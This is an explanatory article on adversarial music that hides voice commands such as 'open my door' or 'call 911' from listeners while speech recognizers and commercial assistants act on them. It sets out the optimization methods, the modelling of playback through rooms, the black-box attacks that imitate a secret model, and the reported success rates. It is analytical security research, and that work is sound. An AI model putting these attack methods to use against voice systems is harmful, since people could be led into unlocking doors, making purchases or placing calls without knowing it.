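# Adversarial voice commands hidden in music played over loudspeakers

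## How a song can carry a command to a voice assistant

Adversarial voice commands in music are altered songs that a speech recognizer (software that turns recorded sound into text) transcribes as an instruction such as "open the door". A person hears only the song, perhaps with some noise. To make such a song, researchers add a small computed signal, called the perturbation, to an existing recording, called the carrier. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) produced more than 200 of them in *CommanderSong*, and later groups extended the idea from open-source recognizers to commercial voice assistants.

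The method depends on voice being an open input. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) described it as a broadcast channel that anyone who can make a sound near the device can use. An attacker could play a recording of a voice asking for airplane mode, but an owner who overheard it would probably recognize an unwanted command and cancel it. If the command is hidden in a song, the owner doesn't recognize it and so has no reason to cancel it. The possible damage depends on what the device will do on a spoken request, and people have connected assistants to door locks, shopping accounts and messages.

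### From sound to action

A spoken request passes through several components before the assistant responds, and a song has to produce the right result in each of them. Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) describes the path of one request, "Alexa, what is the weather in Menlo Park", from the room to the spoken reply.

As the sound travels through the air, it weakens with distance, bounces off walls and furniture, and mixes with other sounds. The microphone turns the result into an electrical signal and adds some noise. Circuits then filter the signal, amplify it and sample it as a series of numbers. Amazon's Echo speakers also combine the signals from several microphones, using a technique called beamforming to emphasize sound from the direction of the person speaking and suppress sound from elsewhere.

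The sound then reaches the wake-word detector, a small program that runs constantly and checks for one phrase, such as "Alexa". The Echo keeps a short stretch of sound in memory and continually overwrites it. According to Amazon, no audio leaves the device until the detector finds the wake word or someone presses the action button. The Echo then streams sound to Amazon's servers, starting a fraction of a second before the wake word, and larger models there check for the wake word again. If they cannot confirm it, processing stops.

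Apple's *Hey Siri* describes a wake-word detector in which a neural network converts the sound at each instant into probabilities for different speech sounds. A second step combines these over time into a confidence score for the whole phrase, and Siri wakes if the score is high enough. In a staged version, Apple added a more precise checker, a component that identifies the speaker, and another that analyses the full utterance to reduce false triggers. A hidden command therefore usually needs a hidden wake word as well, which may have to pass more than one detector. No wake word is needed when the assistant is already awake, for instance after it has asked the user a question.

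Once awake, the assistant passes the sound to the speech recognizer, which cuts it into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each frame to a short list of numbers called acoustic features. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, describes the most common method. A Fourier transform measures the strength of each frequency in the frame. A filter then rescales the result to resemble human hearing, giving extra weight to speech frequencies, from 100 Hz to 8 kHz. A logarithm approximates how people perceive loudness, and a final transform keeps the few components that hold most of the information. The rest is discarded, so two sounds that people hear as different can have nearly the same features.

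The acoustic model estimates which speech sound these features represent in each frame. In many recognizers the units are phonemes, the smallest sounds that make up words ("Echo" has three). The model also produces these estimates for a guitar chord, if the earlier filters let the chord through. Its raw output for the word "lock" might be something like "llo-ockk". A decoder turns this output into text, using a language model that holds the probabilities of word sequences. Amazon's examples of competing candidates include "what is the weather in menlo park" and "watt is the whether in men lo park", and Alexa acts on the candidate with the highest score. Some newer recognizers replace much of this chain with one neural network that converts sound to letters.

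In the last stage, language-understanding software classifies the transcribed request as a question about weather, picks out the place and passes both to an application, which Amazon calls a skill. The skill fetches the forecast and the assistant speaks it. Amazon does not pass voice recordings to skills, so a skill cannot tell that a command came from a song. More recent assistants can skip the separate transcription by using an audio-language model, which takes sound directly and in some products can call tools itself (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*).

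### Adversarial examples

An altered song of this kind is an adversarial example. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines this as an input that closely resembles an original sample but changes a model's prediction to one the attacker has chosen. Before the idea was applied to speech, much of the work concerned spam filters and then images, where a change too small to see could make a neural network mislabel a picture.

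Finding the perturbation is an optimization problem. Write x for the song, δ for the perturbation, f for the recognizer and y for the command. The standard formulation, which Abdullah and colleagues take from the work on images, looks for the δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + c · ‖δ‖

The first term, the loss, measures how far the recognizer's output for the altered song is from the command. The second measures the size of the perturbation, and the constant c sets how much that size counts. A larger c favours a fainter perturbation, which is more likely to fail to produce the command. A computer starts from the unaltered song and calculates which tiny change to the sound would reduce the sum fastest. It makes that change and repeats the calculation until the recognizer outputs the command. Engineers use the same procedure, gradient descent, to train neural networks,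 but here it changes the sound instead of the model.

To compute the gradient directly, the attacker needs the model's parameters. An attack computed with that full knowledge is called a white-box attack. This assumes a lot, but according to NIST, the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can observe only the model's outputs, as is usual for an outsider attacking a commercial assistant. The attacker can send the target many sounds and learn from the transcripts, or compute the song on a different model and test whether it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

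Researchers disagree about how readily adversarial audio transfers between recognizers. Abdullah and colleagues found that audio made by gradient descent almost never transferred, even between two copies of one recognizer that shared their design, training data, settings and initial random seeds. A year later, however, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, reported transferring examples from the open-source recognizer DeepSpeech to commercial systems, including Microsoft's. They blamed the earlier failures on audio that contained too weak a trace of the target phrase, not on a general obstacle in speech recognition itself. The two results can be reconciled, because a faint perturbation fitted to the quirks of one model is unlikely to work on another, while one with more of the actual sound of the phrase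 is more likely to transfer, though it is probably also easier to hear. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) still named this kind of overfitting as the reason such audio loses its effect on unfamiliar models.

Many experiments feed the altered song to the recognizer as a file, so the model receives exactly the numbers that the attacker computed. An attack over the air has to survive a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, each of which changes those numbers. Yuan and colleagues found that songs the recognizer decoded correctly as files typically failed when played aloud. In an ordinary home or office, they attributed most of the problem to electronic noise from the loudspeaker and distortion in the receiving device, with background noise a lesser cause. The general remedy is to include the expected distortion in the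 optimization, so that the search finds a perturbation that still works after it has been distorted. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) treats survival across rooms and hardware as a form of transfer in its own right. It is separate from transfer between models, and a song may achieve either without the other.

### Why songs

Almost any sound could carry a command. Yuan and colleagues chose songs first of all because people willingly play them on phones and radios, from streaming libraries and on YouTube, so the attacker does not have to be in the room. An altered recording can also reach as many listeners as the original could, since copies cost nothing.

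Music also helps hide the command. It is loud, dense and constantly changing, and a loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible when the two are close in pitch or time, an effect called masking. The command does not need to resemble the lyrics. Yuan and colleagues avoided songs whose words were close to the command, because a listener who hears someone sing about opening a door may notice a hidden command to open one.

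The same density also makes the attack harder, because the recognizer has to output the command despite the singer and the band, and every change that helps it do so takes the recording further from the original. Yuan and colleagues chose to stay close to the original song and accept some loss of reliability. This was practical because a command like "open the door" lasts about two seconds, so it can be repeated many times in one song, and only one copy has to be recognized. If each copy has a 30% chance of working, and the copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of four works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Real copies are not independent, since they share a loudspeaker and a room. Repetition therefore helps most against chance failures, and less against a problem like a noisy room, which may make all four copies fail.

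Two earlier methods hid commands without using music. Carlini and colleagues distorted spoken commands until people could hardly understand them, though they could still hear a strange noise. *DolphinAttack* (2017) put the command on ultrasound, above the range of human hearing, and relied on an imperfection in the microphone to bring it back into the audible range. This method needs special equipment near the target, while a song needs only an ordinary loudspeaker.

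### How loud the perturbation is

Most studies report the strength of the perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels. Here the song counts as the signal and the perturbation as the noise:

SNR = 10 log₁₀ (power of the song ÷ power of the perturbation)

A lower SNR means a louder perturbation relative to the song, and at 0 dB the two have equal power. The ratio of the perturbation's power to the song's is 10^(−SNR/10), with the SNR in decibels. At 14 dB, this is 10^(−1.4), or about 4%. Power grows with the square of amplitude, the size of the swings in the sound wave, so the same perturbation has about 20% of the song's amplitude. At 1.3 dB, the perturbation has 74% of the song's power and 86% of its amplitude.

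| SNR | Perturbation's power relative to the song | Perturbation's amplitude relative to the song |
|---|---|---|
| 18.6 dB | 1.4% | 12% |
| 14 dB | 4% | 20% |
| 1.7 dB | 68% | 82% |
| 1.3 dB | 74% | 86% |

Yuan and colleagues reported average signal-to-noise ratios, which compare the song with the change made to it, of 14 to 18.6 dB for songs given to the recognizer as files, and 1.7 and 1.3 dB for songs made to be played aloud. Making the songs work over the air lowered the ratio by more than 12 dB. At 14 dB, the change has about 4% of the song's power, and they concluded from this that listeners should not notice it in the file versions. That conclusion is less obvious given that the change has a fifth of the song's amplitude.

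Chen and colleagues point out in their 2021 survey that SNR measures how much the recording changed, whereas stealth depends on what people perceive. A drum beat at the same pitch can mask a fairly strong perturbation, while a much weaker one can stand out in a pause. SNR also depends on how much of the clip it is averaged over. If a perturbation occupies five seconds of a 20-second clip of even loudness, the SNR is 6 dB higher over the whole clip than over the altered part, although the sound is the same.

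### Three questions for every study

Yuan and colleagues began by asking whether the song triggers the machine, whether a person notices the command, and whether the song can reach a victim. These questions are also worth asking about each of the later experiments.

A reported success rate depends on what the researchers counted. A command success rate is the share of target commands for which they found at least one working song. A playback success rate is the share of plays of one given song that trigger the target command. These rates can differ widely. *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a study of commercial assistants, counted a song as working if the device carried out the command at least twice within 30 plays. A song that worked only twice in 30 plays would have a playback success rate of about 7%, but its command would still count as a full success in the command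 success rate.

Listeners can also notice a hidden command in different ways. They may hear that something is wrong with the music and blame a cheap loudspeaker, pick out words that do not belong to the song, or understand the command. Only a listener who understands the command knows what the device is about to do, but an odd noise could be enough to make someone switch the music off.

For the attack to work outside a laboratory, the song has to reach a loudspeaker that the victim can hear, survive any processing by a broadcaster or streaming service, and play close enough to a device that is ready to accept the command. *Devil's Whisper* assumed a loudspeaker between 5 centimetres and 2 metres from the target.

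## Laboratory attacks with full access to the speech recognizer

Researchers first got songs to carry commands across a room by attacking open-source recognizers, whose parameters anyone can download. The three main experiments used two of these, Kaldi and DeepSpeech. Kaldi has a separate acoustic model and decoder. DeepSpeech outputs letters from a single recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next.

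### Matching the song's labels to the command's

Yuan and colleagues attacked Kaldi, which represents each phoneme as a short sequence of states. Each state has a numbered label, and for each frame of sound the neural network gives a probability for every label. For example, when Kaldi decodes the word "Echo", the opening vowel appears as label 6383 for one frame and label 5760 for the next several. If another sound produces the same sequence of labels, Kaldi will decode it as that vowel too.

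The attack compares two sequences of labels. One comes from the song, and consists of the most likely label in each frame. The other, b, comes from a clean recording of the command, which a text-to-speech program can supply. The search then looks for the perturbation δ that brings the two sequences closest together:

minimize ‖g(x + δ) − b‖₁, with |δ(t)| ≤ l at every instant t

Here x is the song and g is the function that turns sound into a sequence of most likely labels. The double bars denote the sum of the frame-by-frame differences between the two sequences. The cap l limits how far the perturbation can move the sound wave at any instant. Any perturbation under the cap is acceptable, whereas the general formula penalizes larger ones.

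The computer probably did not minimize exactly the published formula. The most likely label changes in jumps, so a tiny change to the sound usually has no effect on it, which leaves gradient descent without a direction to follow. The label numbers are also largely arbitrary, so label 5760 may be no closer in sound to 5761 than to 6383. The search presumably used the underlying probabilities, which change smoothly, but Yuan and colleagues do not describe that step.

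They also shortened the part of the song that had to change. They estimated that people need six or more frames to identify a phoneme, while most recognizers need only three or four, so they removed repeated frames from the command's sequence before matching the song to it.

The researchers' main test used 26 pop, rock, rap and soft songs and 12 commands, such as "Okay google read mail" and "Echo open the front door". When they gave Kaldi the altered songs as files, it decoded every word of every command, at average signal-to-noise ratios of 14 to 18.6 dB. They report making more than 200 altered songs, but pairing every song with every command would give 312. Their listening test covered file versions of 20 songs and playback versions of six others, so they may have used only those 20 here, which would give 240. Computing each altered song took one to two hours on average, depending on the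 command. Commands with words such as "GPS" and "airplane" took longer, perhaps because those words were rare in Kaldi's training data.

Two smaller experiments tested what the music contributes. When silence replaced the music, Kaldi still decoded the command, but the audio sounded much like someone speaking it. Yuan and colleagues then subtracted an original song from its altered version and tested the remaining perturbation alone, and the attack failed. They concluded that fragments of sound in the music combine with the perturbation to form the command.

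The silent carrier is better evidence for this than the subtraction test. It shows that without music, the perturbation has to supply all the speech sounds, and people can then hear them. In the subtraction test, the perturbation might have failed alone whatever the music contained, because the search only required it to work together with the song.

### Playing the songs aloud

To make songs that would survive a loudspeaker, Yuan and colleagues added noise, n, to the calculation:

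minimize ‖g(x + δ + n) − b‖₁

The noise is added only during the search, not to the finished song. Yuan and colleagues first measured real noise by playing songs in a very quiet room, recording them and subtracting the originals from the recordings. They noted in their conference talk that this method requires access to the loudspeaker and the receiver, and that the resulting song may work only on those devices. They then replaced the measured noise with random numbers within a fixed range, which requires access to neither device.

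They knew of no commercial voice assistant built on Kaldi, so they made a substitute. An iPhone 6S recorded the song from 1.5 metres away in a meeting room of 16 by 8 metres, and they passed the recording to Kaldi. They tested two commands on three loudspeakers:

| Loudspeaker | "Echo ask capital one to make a credit card payment" (1.7 dB) | "Okay google call" and a nine-digit number (1.3 dB) |
|---|---|---|
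| JBL portable speaker | 90% | 96% |
| ASUS laptop | 82% | 60% |
| SENMATE broadcast equipment | 72% | 70% |

The JBL speaker had the highest success rate on both commands, which Yuan and colleagues attributed to its sound quality. The laptop's success rate differed by 22 percentage points between the two commands, so success depended on the command as well as the equipment.

Yuan and colleagues defined success as the share of the command's words that Kaldi decoded correctly, and they give no other definition for the playback test. These percentages are therefore not the share of plays that succeeded. The call command has 12 words. If Kaldi got 96% of them right, the share of plays with a perfect transcript could be anywhere from 52%, if each failed play lost one word, to 96%, if each lost all 12. For the laptop's 60%, the share of perfect transcripts could be anywhere from zero to 60%. A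 transcript with even one wrong digit would send the call to the wrong number. Yuan and colleagues do not report how many songs they played or how many times they played each one.

The test also left out much of what a real assistant does. It had no wake-word detector, so "Echo" and "Okay google" were only words for Kaldi to transcribe, and no software acted on the transcript. The experiment did show that the hidden words could pass through a loudspeaker, a room and a phone's microphone and still reach an ordinary recognizer largely intact.

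To achieve this, they needed a much stronger perturbation. Yuan and colleagues varied the amount of random noise in the search and found that more noise raised the success rate but made the song resemble the original less and the spoken command more. In one setting at 4 dB, they reported 88% success and a 90% correlation with the original song. They calculated that correlation from acoustic features, so it is only a rough guide to what people hear. They expected that listeners would also recognize the command if there was enough noise, although none did in their survey.

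### Transfer to other recognizers

Yuan and colleagues also tried their songs on recognizers they had not designed them for. They tested two products from iFLYTEK, a large Chinese speech-technology company that keeps its models secret. They submitted the songs as files to iFLYREC, an online transcription service, and played them through loudspeakers to iFLYTEK Input, a dictation app for phones. For both, they used the noisier songs made for playback.

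"Open the door" and "good night" scored 100% on both products. "Airplane mode on" scored 66% on iFLYREC and 0% on the app. If these scores also count individual words, a recognizer could get about 66% by transcribing two of the three words correctly every time and never the whole command. The number of songs behind each percentage is again missing.

The results for the other two commands are still notable, because the researchers had no access to iFLYTEK's models and the app received the sound through the air. But the commands were short and contained no wake word. The app transcribed speech, so an attack succeeded if the words appeared on the screen.

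By contrast, when Yuan and colleagues gave DeepSpeech several songs as files, including some made for playback, it decoded none of them correctly. The playback versions have a relatively strong perturbation, which should help transfer if it usually fails because traces of the phrase are too weak. That was evidently not enough for a recognizer built as differently as DeepSpeech.

They then took ten of the songs and altered them further with an existing attack on DeepSpeech, until DeepSpeech transcribed the commands. Kaldi still recognized the commands in the altered songs, so one recording can work on two very different recognizers. But this second step needed full access to DeepSpeech, so it was not a case of transfer. They tested the combined songs only as files.

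### Adding the room to the calculation

Random noise is a reasonable stand-in for hiss and electronic interference. A room changes sound in another way, because the microphone picks up each note directly from the loudspeaker and then again, slightly later and usually weaker, from the walls and furniture. Engineers describe this with an impulse response, which is what a microphone would record if the loudspeaker produced a single very short click. Once they have the response h, they can calculate how any recording x would sound over the same path:

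x_h(n) = h(0)x(n) + h(1)x(n−1) + h(2)x(n−2) + …

Each sample of the recorded sound is a weighted sum of the current and earlier samples of the original, an operation called convolution. Unlike added random noise, the echoes depend on the song and overlap with its later notes.

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, included such echoes in an attack on DeepSpeech. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already made DeepSpeech transcribe phrases of their choice from altered files, but their audio failed when played aloud. Matching labels frame by frame was not an option either, according to Yakura and Sakuma, because a recurrent network's output for one moment also depends on other moments. They adjusted the whole sound wave to reduce the error for the whole phrase. In the notation used earlier, with B for a filter, h for a room's impulse response,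 w for random noise and ∗ for convolution, they minimized:

the average over h and w of ℓ(f(h ∗ (x + B(δ)) + w), y) + c · ‖δ‖

A filter confines the perturbation to frequencies that ordinary loudspeakers and microphones reproduce well. The search for a perturbation then simulates playing the altered music in many rooms, using 615 recorded impulse responses, and adds noise to each result. A perturbation that works in only one room scores badly on average, so the search favours perturbations that work in most rooms.

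Averaging over possible distortions comes from work on images by Anish Athalye and colleagues. They optimized the surface of a 3D-printed turtle for many views at once, so that an image classifier labelled it a rifle from almost every angle.

Yakura and Sakuma tested each part's contribution by repeating the attack with parts removed, using the phrase "hello world". No part worked alone. The filter and noise worked together, but only at music-to-perturbation ratios of −4.2 dB for one piece of music and −3.8 dB for the other, meaning the perturbation was about two and a half times as powerful as the music. Adding the room responses, which model echoes, raised the ratios to 9.3 and 11.8 dB and cut the perturbation's power by a factor of more than 20. Modelling echoes is therefore the clearest explanation for why their clips needed less change than the songs of Yuan and colleagues.

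Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, applied the same principle to Kaldi, but simulated the rooms instead of collecting recordings from them. Their simulator treats a room as a plain box. Ten numbers describe it: three for its dimensions, three each for the positions of the loudspeaker and the microphone, and one for how long sound takes to die away. The search draws a room at random, adjusts the audio to work in it, then draws another. It looks for the altered audio x′ that gives the command the highest average probability:

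x′ = the x that maximizes the average over h of P(y | x_h)

The attacker doesn't need to visit or measure the victim's room. The search can also use a model of human hearing, similar to the one in MP3 compression, to keep the perturbation where the original sound will mask it. Schönherr and colleagues did not use this model in their tests with music.

### Success rates before and after selection

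Yakura and Sakuma reported 100% success with every combination of music and phrase they tried, while only one of the 20 music examples in the main test by Schönherr and colleagues worked. Much of the gap comes from when each group chose which examples to count.

Yakura and Sakuma used two four-second clips, one from Bach's first cello suite and one with singing, from "To the Sky" by the American act Owl City. They paired each clip with three short phrases. They played each version ten times through a small loudspeaker in a meeting room, about half a metre from a microphone, and ten times over FM radio. They counted a play as successful only if DeepSpeech transcribed the exact phrase, which is a stricter measure than the share of words transcribed correctly.

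| Music and phrase | SNR of the version with 100% success | SNR of a fainter version | Loudspeaker success of the fainter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach, "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 11.9 dB | 60% |
| Bach, "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 6.6 dB | 60% |
| Bach, "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 4.2 dB | 80% |
| Owl City, "hello world" | 11.8 dB | 12.2 dB | 70% |
| Owl City, "open the door" | 13.4 dB | 14.6 dB | 90% |
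| Owl City, "ok google" | 2.6 dB | 8.7 dB | 90% |

The phrase made a large difference. For "ok google" in the Bach clip, the perturbation needed about 95% of the music's power, compared with less than 5% for "open the door" in the Owl City clip. Yakura and Sakuma write that the Bach clips had the higher ratios, but their tables show higher ratios for Owl City with every phrase. This looks like a wording slip, because their explanation fits the tables. They suggest that the singing already contains sounds that help form the phrase, as Yuan and colleagues had proposed. With only one clip of each kind, the difference could equally come from another feature of the recordings.

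The 100% figures describe clips that Yakura and Sakuma selected for their success. For each combination, they saved 500 intermediate versions and played each one ten times, which took more than 18 hours. They then reported the version with the highest SNR among those that never failed on either route. A version that works 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of succeeding ten times in a row and about a 1% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, so a few of the hundreds of versions could pass by luck. Choosing the successful version with the faintest perturbation makes it more likely that the reported one did, and Yakura and Sakuma do not report testing the selected versions again.

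The 14.6 dB version of "open the door" in the Owl City clip missed the 100% group by a single failure in 20 plays. The true success rates are probably high but somewhat below 100%, and they apply to one room and one short distance.

Schönherr and colleagues made 20 altered examples for each kind of carrier. They played each example five times in a laboratory of about 8 by 7 metres, with the loudspeaker and microphone about 3 metres apart. They excluded from the playback test any examples so loud that the sound wave exceeded the range of the file. They reported how many examples succeeded, counting only those for which Kaldi transcribed the target without error, but they do not specify whether one perfect transcript in five plays was enough.

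One of the 20 music examples succeeded, compared with five of the 20 speech examples and none of the 20 birdsong examples. The average word error rate for music was 61.1%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the target. Kaldi must therefore have decoded at least 39% of the target words correctly on average. That would be the music attack's score by the measure that Yuan and colleagues used, although only 5% of the examples produced the whole command.

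Schönherr and colleagues argue that an attacker would make a batch of examples and keep the best, so one success is enough. This is fair if the attacker can test the batch in conditions like the victim's. Otherwise, the attacker would not know which of the 20 songs to use.

They also compared their general method with one adapted to the laboratory's dimensions and acoustics, and concluded that the general one was clearly better. For music, however, the adapted method had two successes and the general method one, and the average error rates were almost equal, at 63.2% and 61.1%. Across music, speech and birdsong together, each method had six successes in 60, though the general method had lower error rates for speech and birdsong. The music results don't favor either method, which suggests that an attacker would gain little from measuring the room in advance.

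The tests in other conditions used only speech as the carrier. In an echoing version of the laboratory, successes fell from five of 20 to none with the same settings, then rose to two with a longer simulated room response. In a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, one or two examples out of 20 worked when the loudspeaker faced the microphone. With furniture or a wall in between, only one example worked in all three rooms combined. Music did worse than speech in the main test, so there is little reason to expect songs to do better in these conditions.

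| | Yuan and colleagues | Yakura and Sakuma | Schönherr and colleagues, music only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizer | Kaldi | DeepSpeech | Kaldi |
| Distortion included in the search | Random noise | Filter, 615 recorded room responses, random noise | Simulated rooms |
| Material played aloud | Songs with two commands; number of songs not reported | Two clips with three phrases each | 20 examples for each method |
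| Distance | 1.5 m | About 0.5 m | About 3 m |
| Plays of each version | Not reported | 10 by loudspeaker, 10 by radio | 5 |
| What they counted | Share of words decoded | Share of plays with the exact phrase | Examples transcribed without error |
| Result | 60–96% | 100% for six selected versions | 1 of 20, or 2 of 20 when adapted to the room |
| Strength of perturbation | SNR 1.3–1.7 dB | SNR 0.2–13.4 dB | Segmental SNR 10.7 dB with the general method |

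The last row mixes two measures. Schönherr and colleagues used the segmental SNR, which averages the decibel ratios of short stretches of audio. If a clip has two equally loud halves, one at 20 dB and the other at 0 dB, its segmental SNR is 10 dB, but its ordinary SNR is only about 3 dB because almost all the added power is in the second half. The perturbation Schönherr and colleagues measured at 10.7 dB was therefore not necessarily fainter than the one at 9.3 dB in the Bach clip.

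Schönherr and colleagues criticized both earlier experiments. They called the playback test by Yuan and colleagues very limited and unsystematic, and wrote that the attack had to be adjusted to particular loudspeakers and recording devices. The first complaint is justified, because Yuan and colleagues did not report the number of songs or plays. The second applies mainly to the measured noise, which Yuan and colleagues had replaced with random noise for this reason. Their success rates still varied considerably between loudspeakers, however.

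They objected that Yakura and Sakuma's attacker needs physical access to the room. The search used recordings from many other rooms and needed no such access. But selecting the best versions depended on thousands of plays in the test room, and nobody has shown how well those clips would work elsewhere.

Schönherr and colleagues also wrote that Amazon's Alexa uses Kaldi, but Yuan and colleagues knew of no product that did. Even if Alexa uses Kaldi, an attacker would not have the parameters of Amazon's model. Schönherr and colleagues accepted that their method would be hard to apply to Alexa, and suggested that an attacker might first have to build a copy of the model.

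Later white-box studies attack newer kinds of model but still simulate playback during the search. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes altered music aimed at systems that translate speech. At each step, the search mixes in a recording of someone talking, to imitate a noisy room, and sometimes adds a randomly chosen room response. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) also assumes full access to the model, but covers only digital delivery, with no loudspeaker or microphone. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) returns to playback through the air and examines ways to make the perturbation harder to hear and how they affect the attack's success. Protopopov still described such attacks as typically detectable by human hearing, eight years after the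 first altered songs.

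## Laboratory attacks on commercial assistants whose models are secret

Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft keep the parameters of their recognizers secret, so an outsider cannot compute the gradient that the attacks on Kaldi and DeepSpeech used. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen and colleagues nevertheless triggered Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft's Cortana and Amazon's Echo with altered songs. Several of them had made the Kaldi songs two years earlier. The group says its attack was the first of this kind on commercial devices.

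### Imitating the target on a few phrases

An attacker learns very little from a failed command, because the assistant may not respond. But Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM also sold speech recognition as an online service. A customer sent in a recording and got back a transcript with a confidence score. Chen and colleagues assumed that each company's service and assistant used the same recognizer or similar ones. If so, they could use the service to develop a song before playing it to the device.

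They first tried transfer alone. Songs computed on Kaldi with the label-matching method of Yuan and colleagues produced only fragments on Google's service, such as "Hey Google" or "phone". Chen and colleagues then added random noise at each step and gave the search momentum, so that each step follows a blend of the current gradient and earlier ones:

new direction = μ · old direction + current gradient (scaled to a standard size)

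The constant μ sets how much of the previous direction carries over into the next step. Changes that help only briefly tend to cancel out, so the song mostly accumulates changes that keep helping. The improved songs transferred to the targets more often, but they were still better fitted to Kaldi.

The attack needed only ten commands for each target, so the researchers trained a small local model to imitate the target on those phrases. Copying an entire commercial recognizer was unrealistic because companies train them on very large private collections of speech. The researchers generated the commands with speech synthesizers, varied the speed of the recordings and added noise. They then sent the results to the online service and kept the recordings it still recognized. Recognizers differ in how much distortion they tolerate, so the surviving recordings contain information about the particular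 target. About 1,500 queries were enough. The researchers also trained the small model on several hours of ordinary speech so that it would not fit only the ten commands.

The search then alternates between the two models. It uses Kaldi's general speech model to move the song towards the sound of the command, then uses the small model to adjust the song towards what the target accepts. If the result still fails, the search returns to Kaldi with the modified song. During the search, the computer submits some versions to the online service and saves those that the service transcribes as the command. In one attempt at "clear notification", Amazon's service transcribed an early version as "I don't". After further adjustments using the small model, the transcript became "notification" and then "clear notification".

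Chen and colleagues also tried leaving out parts of the method. With only an imitation of Google's recognizer, trained with 5,100 queries, one of four commands worked on Google's service and none worked on Google Home. When they instead alternated between Kaldi and a small model that had learned nothing from Google's recognizer, one of four commands worked on the service and on Google Assistant, and none worked on Google Home. The full method had made all of these commands work on Google's service. The tests were small and covered only one company, but they support the claim that neither general speech knowledge nor imitation is enough alone.

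### Forty-nine of 50 commands

In the main test, in October 2019, Chen and colleagues tried ten phrases on each of five targets. They found a working song for 49 of the 50 combinations, compared with 13 by transfer alone. They played each working song 30 times, and the table also gives the total number of successful plays.

| Target | Commands by transfer alone | Commands by the full method | Successful plays, full method | Average SNR |
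|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant on a phone | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 120 of 300 (40%) | 9.0 dB |
| Google Home Mini | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 185 of 270 (69%) | 8.8 dB |
| Microsoft Cortana on a phone | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 147 of 300 (49%) | 10.6 dB |
| Amazon Echo | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 177 of 300 (59%) | 12.1 dB |
| IBM's online service, from a recording | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 158 of 300 (53%) | 7.9 dB |

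IBM had no assistant device to test, so the researchers played each song aloud, recorded it on a phone and sent the recording to IBM's service. The phrases were everyday sentences, such as "Business is the activity of making money", with no wake word. Without the IBM cases, the full method succeeded in 39 of 40 cases and transfer alone in 10 of 40, so the percentages hardly change.

The other 40 commands included the wake word. In the earlier tests, Kaldi only had to transcribe "Echo" and "Okay google", but these songs had to wake a real device and give it an instruction. Some of the instructions could do harm. "Echo, open my door" worked in 17 of 30 plays, and "Okay Google, call 911" worked in 19 plays on the phone and 25 on Google Home.

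Chen and colleagues counted a success when the device responded as it would to the same command from a person, even if the requested action did not take place. "Okay Google, take a picture" scored 24 of 30 on Google Home, although they note on their demonstration page that the device could not take photos. They used an iPhone SE for nine of the ten Google Assistant successes. The song for the tenth, "turn on the WiFi", failed on that phone, but they counted it after it worked on an iPhone 8 with a different loudspeaker.

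The results for Amazon cast doubt on the assumption that a company's online service and its assistant behave alike. The full method worked for only four of ten commands on Amazon's service but for all ten on the Echo. None of the songs for "Echo, what is the weather?" worked on the service, yet one triggered the Echo in all 30 plays. The Echo also always recognized the commands in a plain synthesized voice, but the service missed some of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that Amazon used different models, or set a lower threshold for commands on the Echo. The mismatch helped the attack in this case, but if a device were stricter than its company's service, a song that passed every test on the service could fail on the device.

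### Success per play

The 98% is a command success rate, and a command counted as a success if a song carrying it worked in only two of 30 plays. A song with a true playback success rate of just 5% has about a 45% chance of reaching that threshold if each play is independent. Trying several songs for a command raises the chance that at least one will reach it.

Most of the songs did much better than the threshold required. Thirty-eight of the 50 commands succeeded in at least ten of 30 plays. Chen and colleagues state that all 38 had success rates over one in three, but their detailed results show two at exactly ten of 30. The median for the 49 working songs was 16 of 30, and the lowest was two of 30, for an IBM sentence about business partnerships.

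If a song works one time in three, the chance that at least one of three independent plays works is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. A song that works two times in 30 needs about ten plays to have an even chance, since 1 − (28/30)¹⁰ is about 50%. Even an unreliable song could therefore be useful to someone who can play it repeatedly near the device, though a single broadcast would probably fail.

These calculations apply only while the equipment and the room stay the same. The songs used for "Okay Google, play music" in the phone and Google Home tests had the same SNR, 11.62 dB, so they were probably the same recording. The command worked in eight of 30 plays on the phone and 28 of 30 on Google Home. In an earlier Google Home test with a different loudspeaker and player, a song for the same command at 11.61 dB worked in three of ten plays. Chen and colleagues say that volume, distance and even the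 brand of loudspeaker can strongly affect success.

### Distance and volume

Chen and colleagues ran the device tests in two meeting rooms, of about 12 and 20 square metres. They played the songs at 65 to 75 dB, against background noise of about 50 dB. The songs were not unusually loud, since the researchers put someone talking three feet away at 65 dB and music in a living room at 76 dB.

Most tests placed the loudspeaker 5 to 50 centimetres from the device, though tests on the Echo went up to 2 metres. The command that worked at 2 metres was "Echo, turn off the light", and "Hey Cortana, open the website" worked at 50 centimetres. These were two of the most reliable commands, with 28 and 29 successes in 30 plays. Chen and colleagues did not report success rates by distance, so the 2-metre result does not show how well a typical song would work across a room.

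### A spoken command mixed into the song

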